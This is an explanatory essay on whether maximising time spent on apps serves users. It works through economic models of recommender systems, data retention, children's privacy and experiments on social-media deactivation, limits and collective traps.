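A privacy policy can make a company's inferences look more extensive than they are. Fortune reports that TikTok's 2026 US policy cites California's privacy law when describing how the company handles sensitive information, which under that law includes citizenship and immigration status. That citation does not show that TikTok tries to infer anyone's immigration status from the videos they watch.

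### How long the records last

A person who watches short videos for an hour a day generates 87,600 reactions in a year. Last year's reactions still pose a risk if the company has kept them.

Most of the companies told the FTC that they had written policies on keeping and deleting data, but only about half of those produced a dedicated policy. Some kept data for as long as they had a business purpose, with no fixed end date. Few automatically deleted inactive accounts. When users asked for deletion, most companies waited 14 to 90 days in case they changed their minds. Some then removed identifying details instead of erasing the data. Khan (2024), then FTC chair, wrote in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* that platforms often kept data indefinitely, "even against users' wishes". Meta's 2022 policy has no general time limit, and the company decides case by case how long it needs information.

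When a company keeps viewing records for a long time, viewers cannot know what will later happen to them. The company may use a future model to infer things from the records that today's models cannot, a hacker may steal them, or the company may sell part of its business and pass them to the new owner, as Meta's policy allows.

### Children's data

A ten-year-old who watches two hours of 15-second videos a day supplies the app with 480 reactions. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers services aimed at children, and other services when they actually know that a user is under 13.

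The second condition gives a general-audience app a reason not to find out whether a user is under 13. Most of the companies told the FTC that they had no child users because children could not create accounts. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2024), then an FTC commissioner, called it absurd that companies said their systems could detect a user aged 13 or 14 but not one under 13. COPPA does not protect teenagers, and the companies that let them join collected their personal information just as they did from adults.

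A group of US states sued Meta in 2023, alleging among other things that it illegally collected and used data from children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta contested the claims. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in June 2026 that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's notice and consent requirements. She left the question of what Meta knew about its under-13 users for trial.

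The trial began on 18 August, and eight days later the states announced a proposed settlement in which Meta admits no wrongdoing. If the court approves it, the case will end without a verdict on what Meta knew. The ruling still leaves Meta in a weaker position than a simple denial suggests, because its remaining defence to this claim was that the law did not apply.

### When time and data come apart

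App owners also collect data outside their apps, and spending less time in an app does not stop this. Some companies give advertisers small pieces of tracking code, called pixels, which report what people do on the advertisers' own websites. Advertisers also upload customer lists, and most of the companies that sold advertising bought information from data brokers, including household income and location. According to its 2022 policy, Meta receives information from partners whether or not a person is logged in or has an account. Someone who cuts her use from two hours to ten minutes a day reveals less through what she watches, but the collection outside the app may not change.

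How much a company learns about its users depends more on what they do in its app than on how long they spend there. A single search for cancer symptoms can reveal more about someone than an evening of watching comedy clips.

More data can also benefit users if it improves predictions and spares them videos they don't want, as VK's new model did. The companies told the FTC that they also used personal data to detect fraud, block abusive accounts and provide captions. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body that includes Meta, objected to the FTC's description of the industry as mass surveillance. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, argued that targeted advertising significantly benefits websites, advertisers and consumers, and that regulators should focus on the collection, sale and retention of data. Khan replied that rules on collection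 will fail if they ignore the advertising income that motivates it, and she reserved judgement on whether consumers had gained overall.

A company could also maximise time spent on its app while keeping very little data. It could test autoplay and infinite scroll using only the average minutes in each test group, show everyone the same popular videos, and delete individual records every night. Its users could still stay up later than they meant to, although the company would probably lose some viewing time, since personalised feeds keep people watching longer, and its adverts would be harder to target.

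## When does more time leave a user worse off?

Extra time in an app leaves a user worse off when it is worth less to them than whatever they would have done instead:

change in welfare = (value per minute − value per minute of the best alternative) × minutes

Suppose a woman could spend this evening phoning a friend, which is worth 1 point a minute to her. An app can show her feed A, which she would watch for 20 minutes, or feed B, which she would watch for 45.

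| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Value per minute | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Minutes watched | 20 | 45 |
| Total value of watching | 30 | 36 |
| Value of phoning a friend for as long | 20 | 45 |
| Change in welfare | +10 | −9 |

A company that maximises time picks feed B, and so does one that maximises the total value of watching, because feed B gives her 36 points and the other feed gives her 30. Feed B is pleasant enough, and it harms her only because she had something better to do. If she were stuck at a bus stop with an alternative worth 0.1 points a minute, feed B would be the better choice, at 31.5 points against 28. The other feed becomes better once the alternative is worth more than 0.24 points a minute, but the app records 45 minutes on feed B in either case.

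The calculation doesn't explain why she would watch feed B for 45 minutes when she would rather phone her friend, since someone who always acted on her own preferences would close the app.

### The two-selves model

Kleinberg and colleagues explain this by modelling a user as two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

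Three numbers describe the content:

- *p* is its *moreishness*, the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- *q* is its *span*, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.

As before, *W* is the value of doing something else for the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Adding the phases together gives the expected session length E[*T*], counted in items, and the expected utility E[*S*],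 which is the model's measure of welfare:

E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both time and utility are zero.

The table shows what happens to a user with *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 as a company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

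| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees the user's sessions triple in length while his utility falls to zero. At 0.9 he would watch 11 items and end up 5 points worse off, so he stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

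This outcome is provably general in the model. If a company can change only moreishness, the level that maximises time always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This weakens the platforms' argument that serving users badly would drive them away. Users in the model would leave an app that was worse than nothing, but a company can take away all of the app's benefit before anyone leaves.

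Even that protection works only if users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume they do. Someone who always expects to watch two items but always watches 11 could keep coming back even though each visit leaves him worse off.

His sessions also differ in ways the average doesn't show. When *p* is 0.8, a session of two items leaves him about 2.2 points better off on average, and a session of ten leaves him about 2.3 points worse off. Sessions of up to seven items benefit him on average, but the 28% that run longer cancel out all of that benefit. If a company surveyed users after each session and found that satisfaction rose with session length and then fell, it could infer that its content was valuable but also very moreish.

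### When maximising time works

Longer sessions can also be a sign of better content. Suppose the company starts from the top row of the table and doubles the man's sessions from two items to four. His utility doubles to 8 if the company does this by raising span from 0.5 to 0.75, but halves to 2 if it does so by raising moreishness from 0 to two thirds. An A/B test that records only session length gives the same result in both cases.

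Which of these happens depends on the content available to the company. Kleinberg and colleagues call the available combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* a *content manifold*. In their party example, chips are very moreish but low in value, and salad is the reverse, so a host can safely rely on what guests eat as a guide only when serving salad. A video app may have both kinds of content, and its managers can't tell them apart from viewing data alone.

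Their first main theorem covers any case in which the content that maximises time differs from the content that maximises utility, with each strictly better on its own measure. The time-maximising content must then be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

A longer span with a lower value per item can leave a user worse off even if he has no impulsive side. Suppose such a user wants to fix a tap. A concise set of videos has a value of 3 per item and a span of 0.5, so he watches two and gains 4 points. A padded series has a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8, so he watches five and gains 2.5. He keeps watching by choice, because each padded video is still worth more to him than stopping. So even for him, longer sessions mean greater happiness only if the value per item stays the same.

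Making content more moreish isn't always bad either, because people often enjoy gripping videos more on reflection. Suppose that each item's value, *v*, is 3 + *p*, so that it rises with moreishness, while *q* stays at 0.5. The man is then best off when *p* is about 0.29. He wastes 0.4 items per session, but his utility is 4.17, compared with 4 for content that wastes none of his time. A company that maximised time would raise *p* to 0.85, where he watches 7.7 items and gains nothing.

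Their other main theorem describes when maximising time is nearly harmless. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above *m*, and that all of it has a value within *d* of some typical value *v*₀. The utility that users lose when the company maximises time is then at most:

2*d* × (session length under the best content for users) + *m*(*v*₀ + *d*)/(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.05, *d* is 0.1, *v*₀ is 3 and sessions last two items with the content that is best for users, then users lose at most 0.56 points out of a possible 4 or so. If *m* is 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 3.5, so the theorem guarantees users almost nothing. The theorem therefore supports maximising time only for a company that already knows its items are about equally valuable and hardly moreish.

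The number of options an app shows also matters. In a version of the model where users pick from a menu, a longer menu gives the reflective self better options but also has more chances to tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one in a menu of five will. A company that maximises time will therefore tend to show more options than is best for users, although Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where the opposite holds.

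The model assumes that items are drawn at random from the same pool throughout a session and that watching today doesn't make anyone want to watch more tomorrow, so it leaves out habit formation. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate *p* or *q* for any real app. They show that long sessions are compatible with low welfare, but not how common that is.

### Preferences that choices don't show

An app can also serve users badly because its operator doesn't know how much they care about what they choose. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items at a time. The user takes the better one or neither, and has no impulsive side. The model measures engagement by how many times users take an item, not by minutes spent.

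Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to everyone else, averaging zero across all users. If one user in a hundred loves them, they are worth 99 to that user. When the share of niche lovers is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing everybody two popular items, because users take something from a popular pair 84% of the time, while most users take something from a mixed pair only 76% of the time.

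Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative called PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations). The platform starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. After every choice, it updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a niche lover, and it switches permanently to popular items if the estimate falls below its starting level. When niche lovers are very rare, they nearly always take the niche item, while other users take it 9% of the time. One round therefore identifies about nine in ten of the users who don't want niche items.

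The size of this loss depends on how much weight the platform gives to future rounds. The discount factor in the table is the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform loses almost no engagement and raises average utility by half. But nearly all of that gain goes to the few users who love niche items, each of whom gains enormously. Everyone else is slightly worse off because they spend about one round with an item they don't want.

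PEAR doesn't measure anyone's utility, but it requires the platform to know in advance how tastes are distributed. Besbes and colleagues simulated a simpler rule that doesn't need this knowledge. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed period, then shows whichever type the user chose more often. They found the same pattern when only a few people valued niche items highly.

The result is weaker evidence against time spent than against clicks. If people watch what they love for longer, watch time might reflect some of the enthusiasm that a yes-or-no choice doesn't capture. Still, the result shows that two feeds with almost identical engagement can differ greatly in value to users.

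### Can users train the feed themselves?

People who dislike what an app shows them can try ignoring it, in the hope that the recommender system will learn. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates the burden this places on them. The paper models each user as a reflective self, which decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive self, which decides how long to stay with it.

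Shirali gives the example of a man who wants calm music while he works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract him. Suppose the singer keeps him listening for 20 minutes and calm music for 10. The recommender system maximises listening time, so it will recommend the singer unless he rejects that recommendation more than half the time.

Turning the singer down has a cost, because he does get something out of those songs. Say that a session with the singer is worth 8 points to him and a session of calm music is worth 10. If he refuses the singer now, he gets nothing this time and 10 points each time after that. If he accepts, he gets 8 points every time. Refusing pays only if he looks far enough ahead, and Shirali shows how far:

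critical horizon = *r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions

Here *r* is what each kind of music is worth to him. A man who plans fewer than five interactions ahead will keep accepting the singer's songs, and the system will keep playing them. He would have to plan ten ahead if the singer were worth 9 points, but only two if the singer were worth 5. So a feed is hardest to correct when the tempting option is nearly as good as the right one, although the user also loses less each time.

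The critical horizon applies when other users' behaviour has led the system to favour the singer. If enough of them also want calm music, the user can get it without planning so far ahead.

A button for signalling disinterest makes it easier for the man to steer the system, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. He can tell the system what he wants and still listen to the singer some of the time. If pressing the button loses him 1 point, the critical horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

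Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the system has accurate information about how they are behaving. Real users don't know how a ranking system will respond to a skip, and may have to refuse many items before they notice any change. The burden on them is probably heavier than in the model.

### Do breaks reduce time or increase it?

Many apps let users set reminders to take a break. In the two-selves model, a break is an item with no value and little moreishness, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. Suppose a company replaces one item in ten with a break in a feed where *p* is 0.75, *q* is 0.5 and *v* is 3. If the breaks never appeal to the impulsive self and leave the reflective self's interest unchanged, sessions shrink from 5 items to 4.3 and utility rises from 1 to 1.7. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks would lower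 utility slightly, from 4 to 3.8, because they would only interrupt someone who would leave on time anyway.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models how often people come back over the long run, rather than how long one session lasts. In this model, good recommendations bring a person back more often, but frequent use wears out their interest, which takes time to recover. The equations come from ecology, where they describe how foxes run short of food after eating too many rabbits.

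Suppose that a user's habit fades at rate *a* and that recommendations strengthen it at rate *b* when interest is full. The share of requests at which the app should suggest a break, if it wants to maximise long-run use, is:

best share of breaks = 1 − 2*a*/*b*, or zero if that is negative

If *b* is four times *a*, the app should suggest a break half the time, and long-run use rises by a third. If *b* is 2.5 times *a*, it should suggest one 20% of the time, and use rises by about 4%. If *b* is less than twice *a*, breaks only reduce use. So the app should suggest breaks most often to the people who respond most strongly to recommendations.

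Saig and Rosenfeld tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes they based on a million real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Their method raised long-run engagement by 5.98% compared with never suggesting breaks. It also beat by 5.74% a simpler rule that suggested a break once use passed a threshold, even though they chose the best threshold for that rule in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, the simpler rule reduced engagement.

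These simulated users followed rules similar to those the method assumes, so the test can't show that real people's interest recovers this way. Saig and Rosenfeld also treat long-run engagement as closely tied to well-being and never measure well-being separately. But if breaks bring a woman back to feed B more often, she loses more evenings with her friend.

Both models could be right about the same app, since a break could shorten tonight's session and make a session next week more likely. A company that tests breaks therefore can't tell from the change in total use whether they help or harm users.

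### When the app changes what people want

A company that follows Saig and Rosenfeld's advice will optimise for use over months instead of the next click. But over that time, a recommender system can also increase use by changing users' tastes.

Suppose a woman loves documentaries and would watch them for ten minutes a day. She would watch football clips for only four minutes a day at first, but after a month she would become a fan and watch for 15. A system that maximises her viewing time today shows her documentaries. Over a year, though, she would watch 3,650 minutes of documentaries or 5,145 minutes of football, so a system that maximises her viewing time for the year shows her football, even if nobody at the company thought of turning her into a fan.

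*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained on long-run engagement have an incentive to cause *preference shifts*, or changes in what users want, that make users easier to satisfy. For example, a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Ordinary engagement measures don't guard against this, because a system could replace all of a person's preferences and still score well as long as she kept watching.

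Carroll and colleagues propose that companies predict such shifts before they release a new system. They train a model on past viewing to estimate how people's preferences would develop under the new system, then compare this with a "safe" path. One possible safe path is how preferences would change if the app showed items at random. To measure the shift, they compare how much a person values the items she chose with how much she would have valued them if her preferences had followed the safe path. If our new football fan values a clip at 9 and would have valued it at 2 on the safe path, that clip adds 7 to the measured shift.

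In tests on simulated users, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise reward over many steps, drove nearly all users' preferences to the same place. A system that optimised only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On the safety measure, the long-horizon system scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for unwanted preference shifts. The penalised system still kept users engaged.

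These figures describe invented users in a deliberately simple world. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their measure flags any large departure from the safe path, so it would also flag harmless changes, such as a teenager discovering opera through an app.

Preference shifts also make it harder to say whether a user is worse off. The woman gave up documentaries for football, which she used to care little about. But she now enjoys it a great deal, and if the company asked her to reflect on whether she was glad to be a football fan, she might sincerely say yes. Comparing her reflective preferences with her behaviour wouldn't reveal the change, because both have shifted.

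### Is the problem the company's incentives or its inferences?

In most of these models, users can end up worse off even if the company earns nothing from their time, although critics often blame advertising for the gap between time and welfare.

| Model | What the platform maximises | Why users lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Time, as a stand-in for utility | It mistakes impulse for preference |
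| Besbes and colleagues | Number of items chosen | It can't see how much users care |
| Shirali | Time | Users must give up rewards to correct it |
| Saig and Rosenfeld | Immediate engagement | Overuse wears out their interest |
| Carroll and colleagues | Long-run engagement | Changing their tastes counts as success |

Kleinberg and colleagues argue most directly that bad inference can leave users worse off. In their model, a company that wants only to make users happy fails because it infers what they want from their behaviour. Replacing a greedy company with a well-meaning one is therefore not enough to solve the problem. Even a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder someone's feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in relied only on what that person watched.

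Incentives still affect whether a company corrects the mistake. Suppose it learns that the man watching six items per session gains nothing from them, and that less moreish content would raise his utility to 4 but cut his sessions to two items. A charity would make the change, but a company that sells advertising would lose two thirds of its income from each of his visits and would need him to visit three times as often to recover it. He might, since the app would now be worth opening, but the company would be risking its income for his benefit.

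In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, the problem is instead impatience. Chasing immediate engagement hurts the company itself, so a greedy company with a longer view would suggest breaks, and users would be better off. In Besbes and colleagues' model, a patient platform could likewise help its niche users while giving up almost no income.

### The charge of paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and a defender of the platforms can reasonably ask why. A nurse who watches cooking clips for an hour after a night shift may say the next day that she should have gone to the gym. That may be her considered view, or she may just be giving the answer she thinks a responsible person would give. If the app cuts her off after 20 minutes to serve her reflective preference, its managers have put their guess about what is good for her above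 her own choice. They may well be wrong about her, and they would be applying the same guess to millions of others.

This is a good argument against taking away things people choose. It is a weaker defence of ranking by time, because an app has to put something first and decide whether to start the next video. A company that chooses whatever keeps people watching longest also favours one of the two selves. Some of the harm in these models does not depend on ranking one self above the other. The man with the dripping tap has only one set of preferences, and the padded series is still worse for him.

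A company can often leave the decision to the user. If the nurse can switch on break reminders, turn off autoplay or press a button to see fewer cooking clips, she decides which of her preferences to follow, and she can ignore a reminder when she wants the full hour. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a company can learn from how many people use such tools. If more people turn on breaks as the company optimises for time, the extra time is probably making them worse off. But many people never open the settings, and the company still has to choose a default for them.

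## Do people spend more time on apps than they want to?

Many people say they do. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 survey of 1,933 American adults in which about 40% wanted to cut their smartphone use by more than a fifth and 42% wanted no change.

Some respondents may only have given the answer that sounded responsible, but the survey was part of an experiment that tested whether respondents would act on their answers. The three economists' earlier paper, also called *Digital Addiction* (2021), first described the experiment.

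### Telling habit apart from weak self-control

Allcott and colleagues call a product addictive if it combines habit formation with self-control problems. A habit forms when using the product today makes a person want it more tomorrow. She has a self-control problem if she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. A habit can be harmless or even useful, as when someone who plays the piano every day finds it easier to sit down and practise. Both show up in an app's records as long hours, so the records can't be used to tell them apart.

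The researchers recruited about 2,000 adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phones or social media. Each participant installed an app that logged time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to be offered a bonus for using these apps less, a tool for limiting their own use, both or neither.

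They used the bonus to measure habit. For three weeks they paid participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the others did, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. They were no longer being paid to stay away, so the most likely explanation is that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

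The researchers used app limits to measure self-control. Participants could set a daily maximum for each app, starting the next day. Their phones blocked an app once they reached its limit, and in most cases they could not immediately override the block. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. People who already used these apps as much as they wanted would gain nothing by locking themselves out. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were also willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

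To work out how much use comes from weak self-control in the long run, Allcott and colleagues put both results into a model. In the model, a person's habit grows with use and fades without it:

habit tomorrow = *ρ* × (habit today + use today)

The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how long the habit lasts, and *γ* measures temptation. In the moment, the person acts as if each minute were worth *γ* more than she judged beforehand.

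Without habit, temptation would add 22 minutes of app use a day, the amount that the limits removed. Habit raises this figure, because using apps more today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. In a simplified calculation, if each extra minute of regular use makes a person want about 0.54 minutes more, the 22 minutes grow to 22 / (1 − 0.54), or about 48. The full model also gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of participants' use.

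The researchers measured the 22 minutes, but the 48 minutes depend on their model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the same tool would probably have had a smaller effect in a settings menu. The estimate may instead be too low, because the researchers assumed that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. It rose when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults more closely. They ran the experiment early in the pandemic and left out TikTok, and short-video feeds have become much more common since.

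People also differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than ten minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a company cut everyone's use by 31%, many of its users would lose time they want to spend on the app.

Participants predicted their use of the apps fairly well. Those with neither a bonus nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4%. This gives some support to the two-selves model's assumption that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them, although predicting minutes is easier than predicting the value of a visit.

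### Do people feel better when they use an app less?

People can use an app more than they want to without it making them much less happy. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an experiment that began with 2,897 people. A randomly chosen group deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. They continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

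Well-being rose by 0.09 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A gain of that size would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up three or four places.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that app. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

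The table compares the two 2020 experiments. The last column is in standard deviations, though the researchers asked different questions about well-being in each.

| Treatment | Payment | Length | Change in use of the apps studied | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for using six apps less | $2.50 per hour | 3 weeks | −56 minutes a day | +0.09 |
| Self-set limits | None | 12 weeks | −22 minutes a day | +0.04 |
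| Leaving Facebook | $150 | 6 weeks | −37 minutes a day | +0.06 |
| Leaving Instagram | $150 | 6 weeks | −20 minutes a day | +0.04 |

All four effects are small. The effect of limits could easily be due to chance, and the Instagram effect was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. The Facebook effect is more certain, but it is about a fifth as large as the effect of a typical psychological treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy. In the bonus experiment, people mainly reported that they could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

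One reason for the small effects may be that people who left one app moved to others. Among participants in the election study who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. For those who left Instagram, total time hardly changed. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence of how people would feel if they spent the time offline.

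The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the study, and only those willing to give up the app for $25 a week could join. People who would have demanded more money may benefit most from the app, so the results may make leaving look better than it would be for the average user. Participants may also have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. Paying the comparison group to leave for a week made this less likely but could not rule it out.

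Heavy users did not clearly benefit more from leaving than light users, which is another reason to doubt that a company can identify the users it harms by how much time they spend. The largest effect, 0.11 standard deviations, was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

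People can spend much more time on apps than they want to even if the effect on their mood is small. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks. If that is the cost of 48 extra minutes a day, each unwanted hour is worth just under 30 cents less to the user than an hour spent on something else.

The loss totals about $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. The brief cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year, beyond what they pay. On these figures, people overuse social media and still gain from it overall. But researchers usually estimate such benefits by asking how much money a person would accept to give up an app while everyone else keeps it.

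### When leaving alone is worse than staying

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers told students that a computer might later make them a random offer, which they would receive only if it was at least the amount they had named. Students had a reason to answer truthfully because if they asked for more than they needed, they could miss an offer they would have liked.

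The researchers then changed what the other students would do. The table gives the average answers of people who used each app.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after the researchers offer other participants at her university money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at her university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

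Users would accept less money to leave an app when fewer of their friends remain on it, as one would expect of an app for keeping in touch. If everyone would leave together, the average user would pay to make that happen. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by separating two things that researchers usually treat as the same:

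value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being left out

The value of using the app is what a user would have to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed. The value of being left out is how much better or worse off she would be without the app when everyone else has it than when nobody does. Most studies assume that this is zero. For TikTok, the averages in the table imply that it is −$79, since 55 = −24 − (−79). The average user is $24 worse off because TikTok exists, but she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one without it, so she stays. Looking only at her own decision to use TikTok would suggest that it benefits her by $55.

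The $79 is only a rough guide, because it is based on treating a deactivation on campus as if TikTok had disappeared, when students would still have friends elsewhere who use it. Some students also doubted that the collective deactivation would happen, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that, for both reasons, the value of the app existing is probably even lower than the students' answers suggest.

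A student in this position may have perfect self-control. Screen-time limits wouldn't help her, because the harm comes from other people's use. The deactivation experiments can't measure this harm, because most of the participants' friends stayed on Facebook. Someone who quits while her friends stay may feel better for scrolling less and worse for missing invitations, so a small overall effect doesn't rule out a large gain if everyone quit.

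A company can also increase time spent by making it more unpleasant to be away. Suppose an app starts emailing absent users about how many of their friends' posts they have missed. More of them return, so minutes and retention both rise, even if nobody enjoys the app any more. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make it unpleasant to go without their products. Their example is the green bubble that marks messages from Android phones on an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by making people without one feel left out.

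*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief by the same researchers, reports why people keep using an app they would like to see switched off. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Non-users were also willing to pay to have the apps switched off, including 83% of those who didn't use TikTok. Only 5% of the students preferred a world without map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to technology.

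The students' answers about TikTok are not entirely consistent. Although 60% of its users would pay for a collective deactivation, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some people may want a shared four-week break but not want TikTok to disappear for good. The sample also included only college students, and only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Older people with fewer friends on these apps might worry less about missing out.

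A newer experiment supports the idea that leaving an app together differs from leaving alone. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared leaving TikTok alone with a proposed US ban that would remove everyone at once. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok, presumably because their friends would move to those apps too. The experiment tested how people replace TikTok, so it does not confirm that most users would be better off without it.

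### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a short-video platform reminded a randomly chosen group of users to go to bed when they were up late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest. During the campaign week, overall use rose by 2.18% and late-night use by 14.75%, or about three extra minutes for someone who normally watches for 20 minutes in those hours. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

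Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender system new data about its users' interests. Suppose a woman likes celebrity videos, but the system underestimates her interest and rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the error. The sleep campaign puts celebrities in her feed, she watches, and the system starts recommending other celebrity videos and continues after the reminders end. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration" because the campaign made the system show users content it would normally have passed over.

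Because the platform assigned people at random, there is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but it is less certain why. A week of later nights might have created a habit that lasted on its own, much as the bonus experiment produced a lasting fall in use. But the platform's records also show that people's feeds changed after the campaign, which habit alone would not explain.

Luo and colleagues see the change as partly an improvement because the system got better at matching people with content they wanted. That conclusion relies on revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. A woman who watches celebrity clips at 3 a.m. may well like them, but the campaign was meant to get her to sleep.

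This experiment does not show that every kind of reminder backfires. The celebrities may have drawn people in, and a plain message on a blank screen would have given the system nothing similar to recommend. The break reminders in Saig and Rosenfeld's model could also increase use, but by letting people's interest recover rather than revealing new interests. The self-set limits differed from both because they blocked the app and left nothing to watch.

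### Watching things that people don't want

Recommender systems can also count wasted time as interest. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, study users who are neither clearly interested in an item nor clearly uninterested. By their definition, a user *hesitates* when she is unsure whether an item interests her and needs some effort to decide. *Tolerance* begins when she carries on with the item after realising that she doesn't want it.

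Suppose a man opens a video about repairing a bicycle. After a minute he suspects it covers the wrong kind of brake, but he spends another three minutes skipping through it in case the right one comes up. The app records four minutes of viewing, which a system that predicts watch time would count as a success, even though he would have been better off with a video that was obviously wrong from the start.

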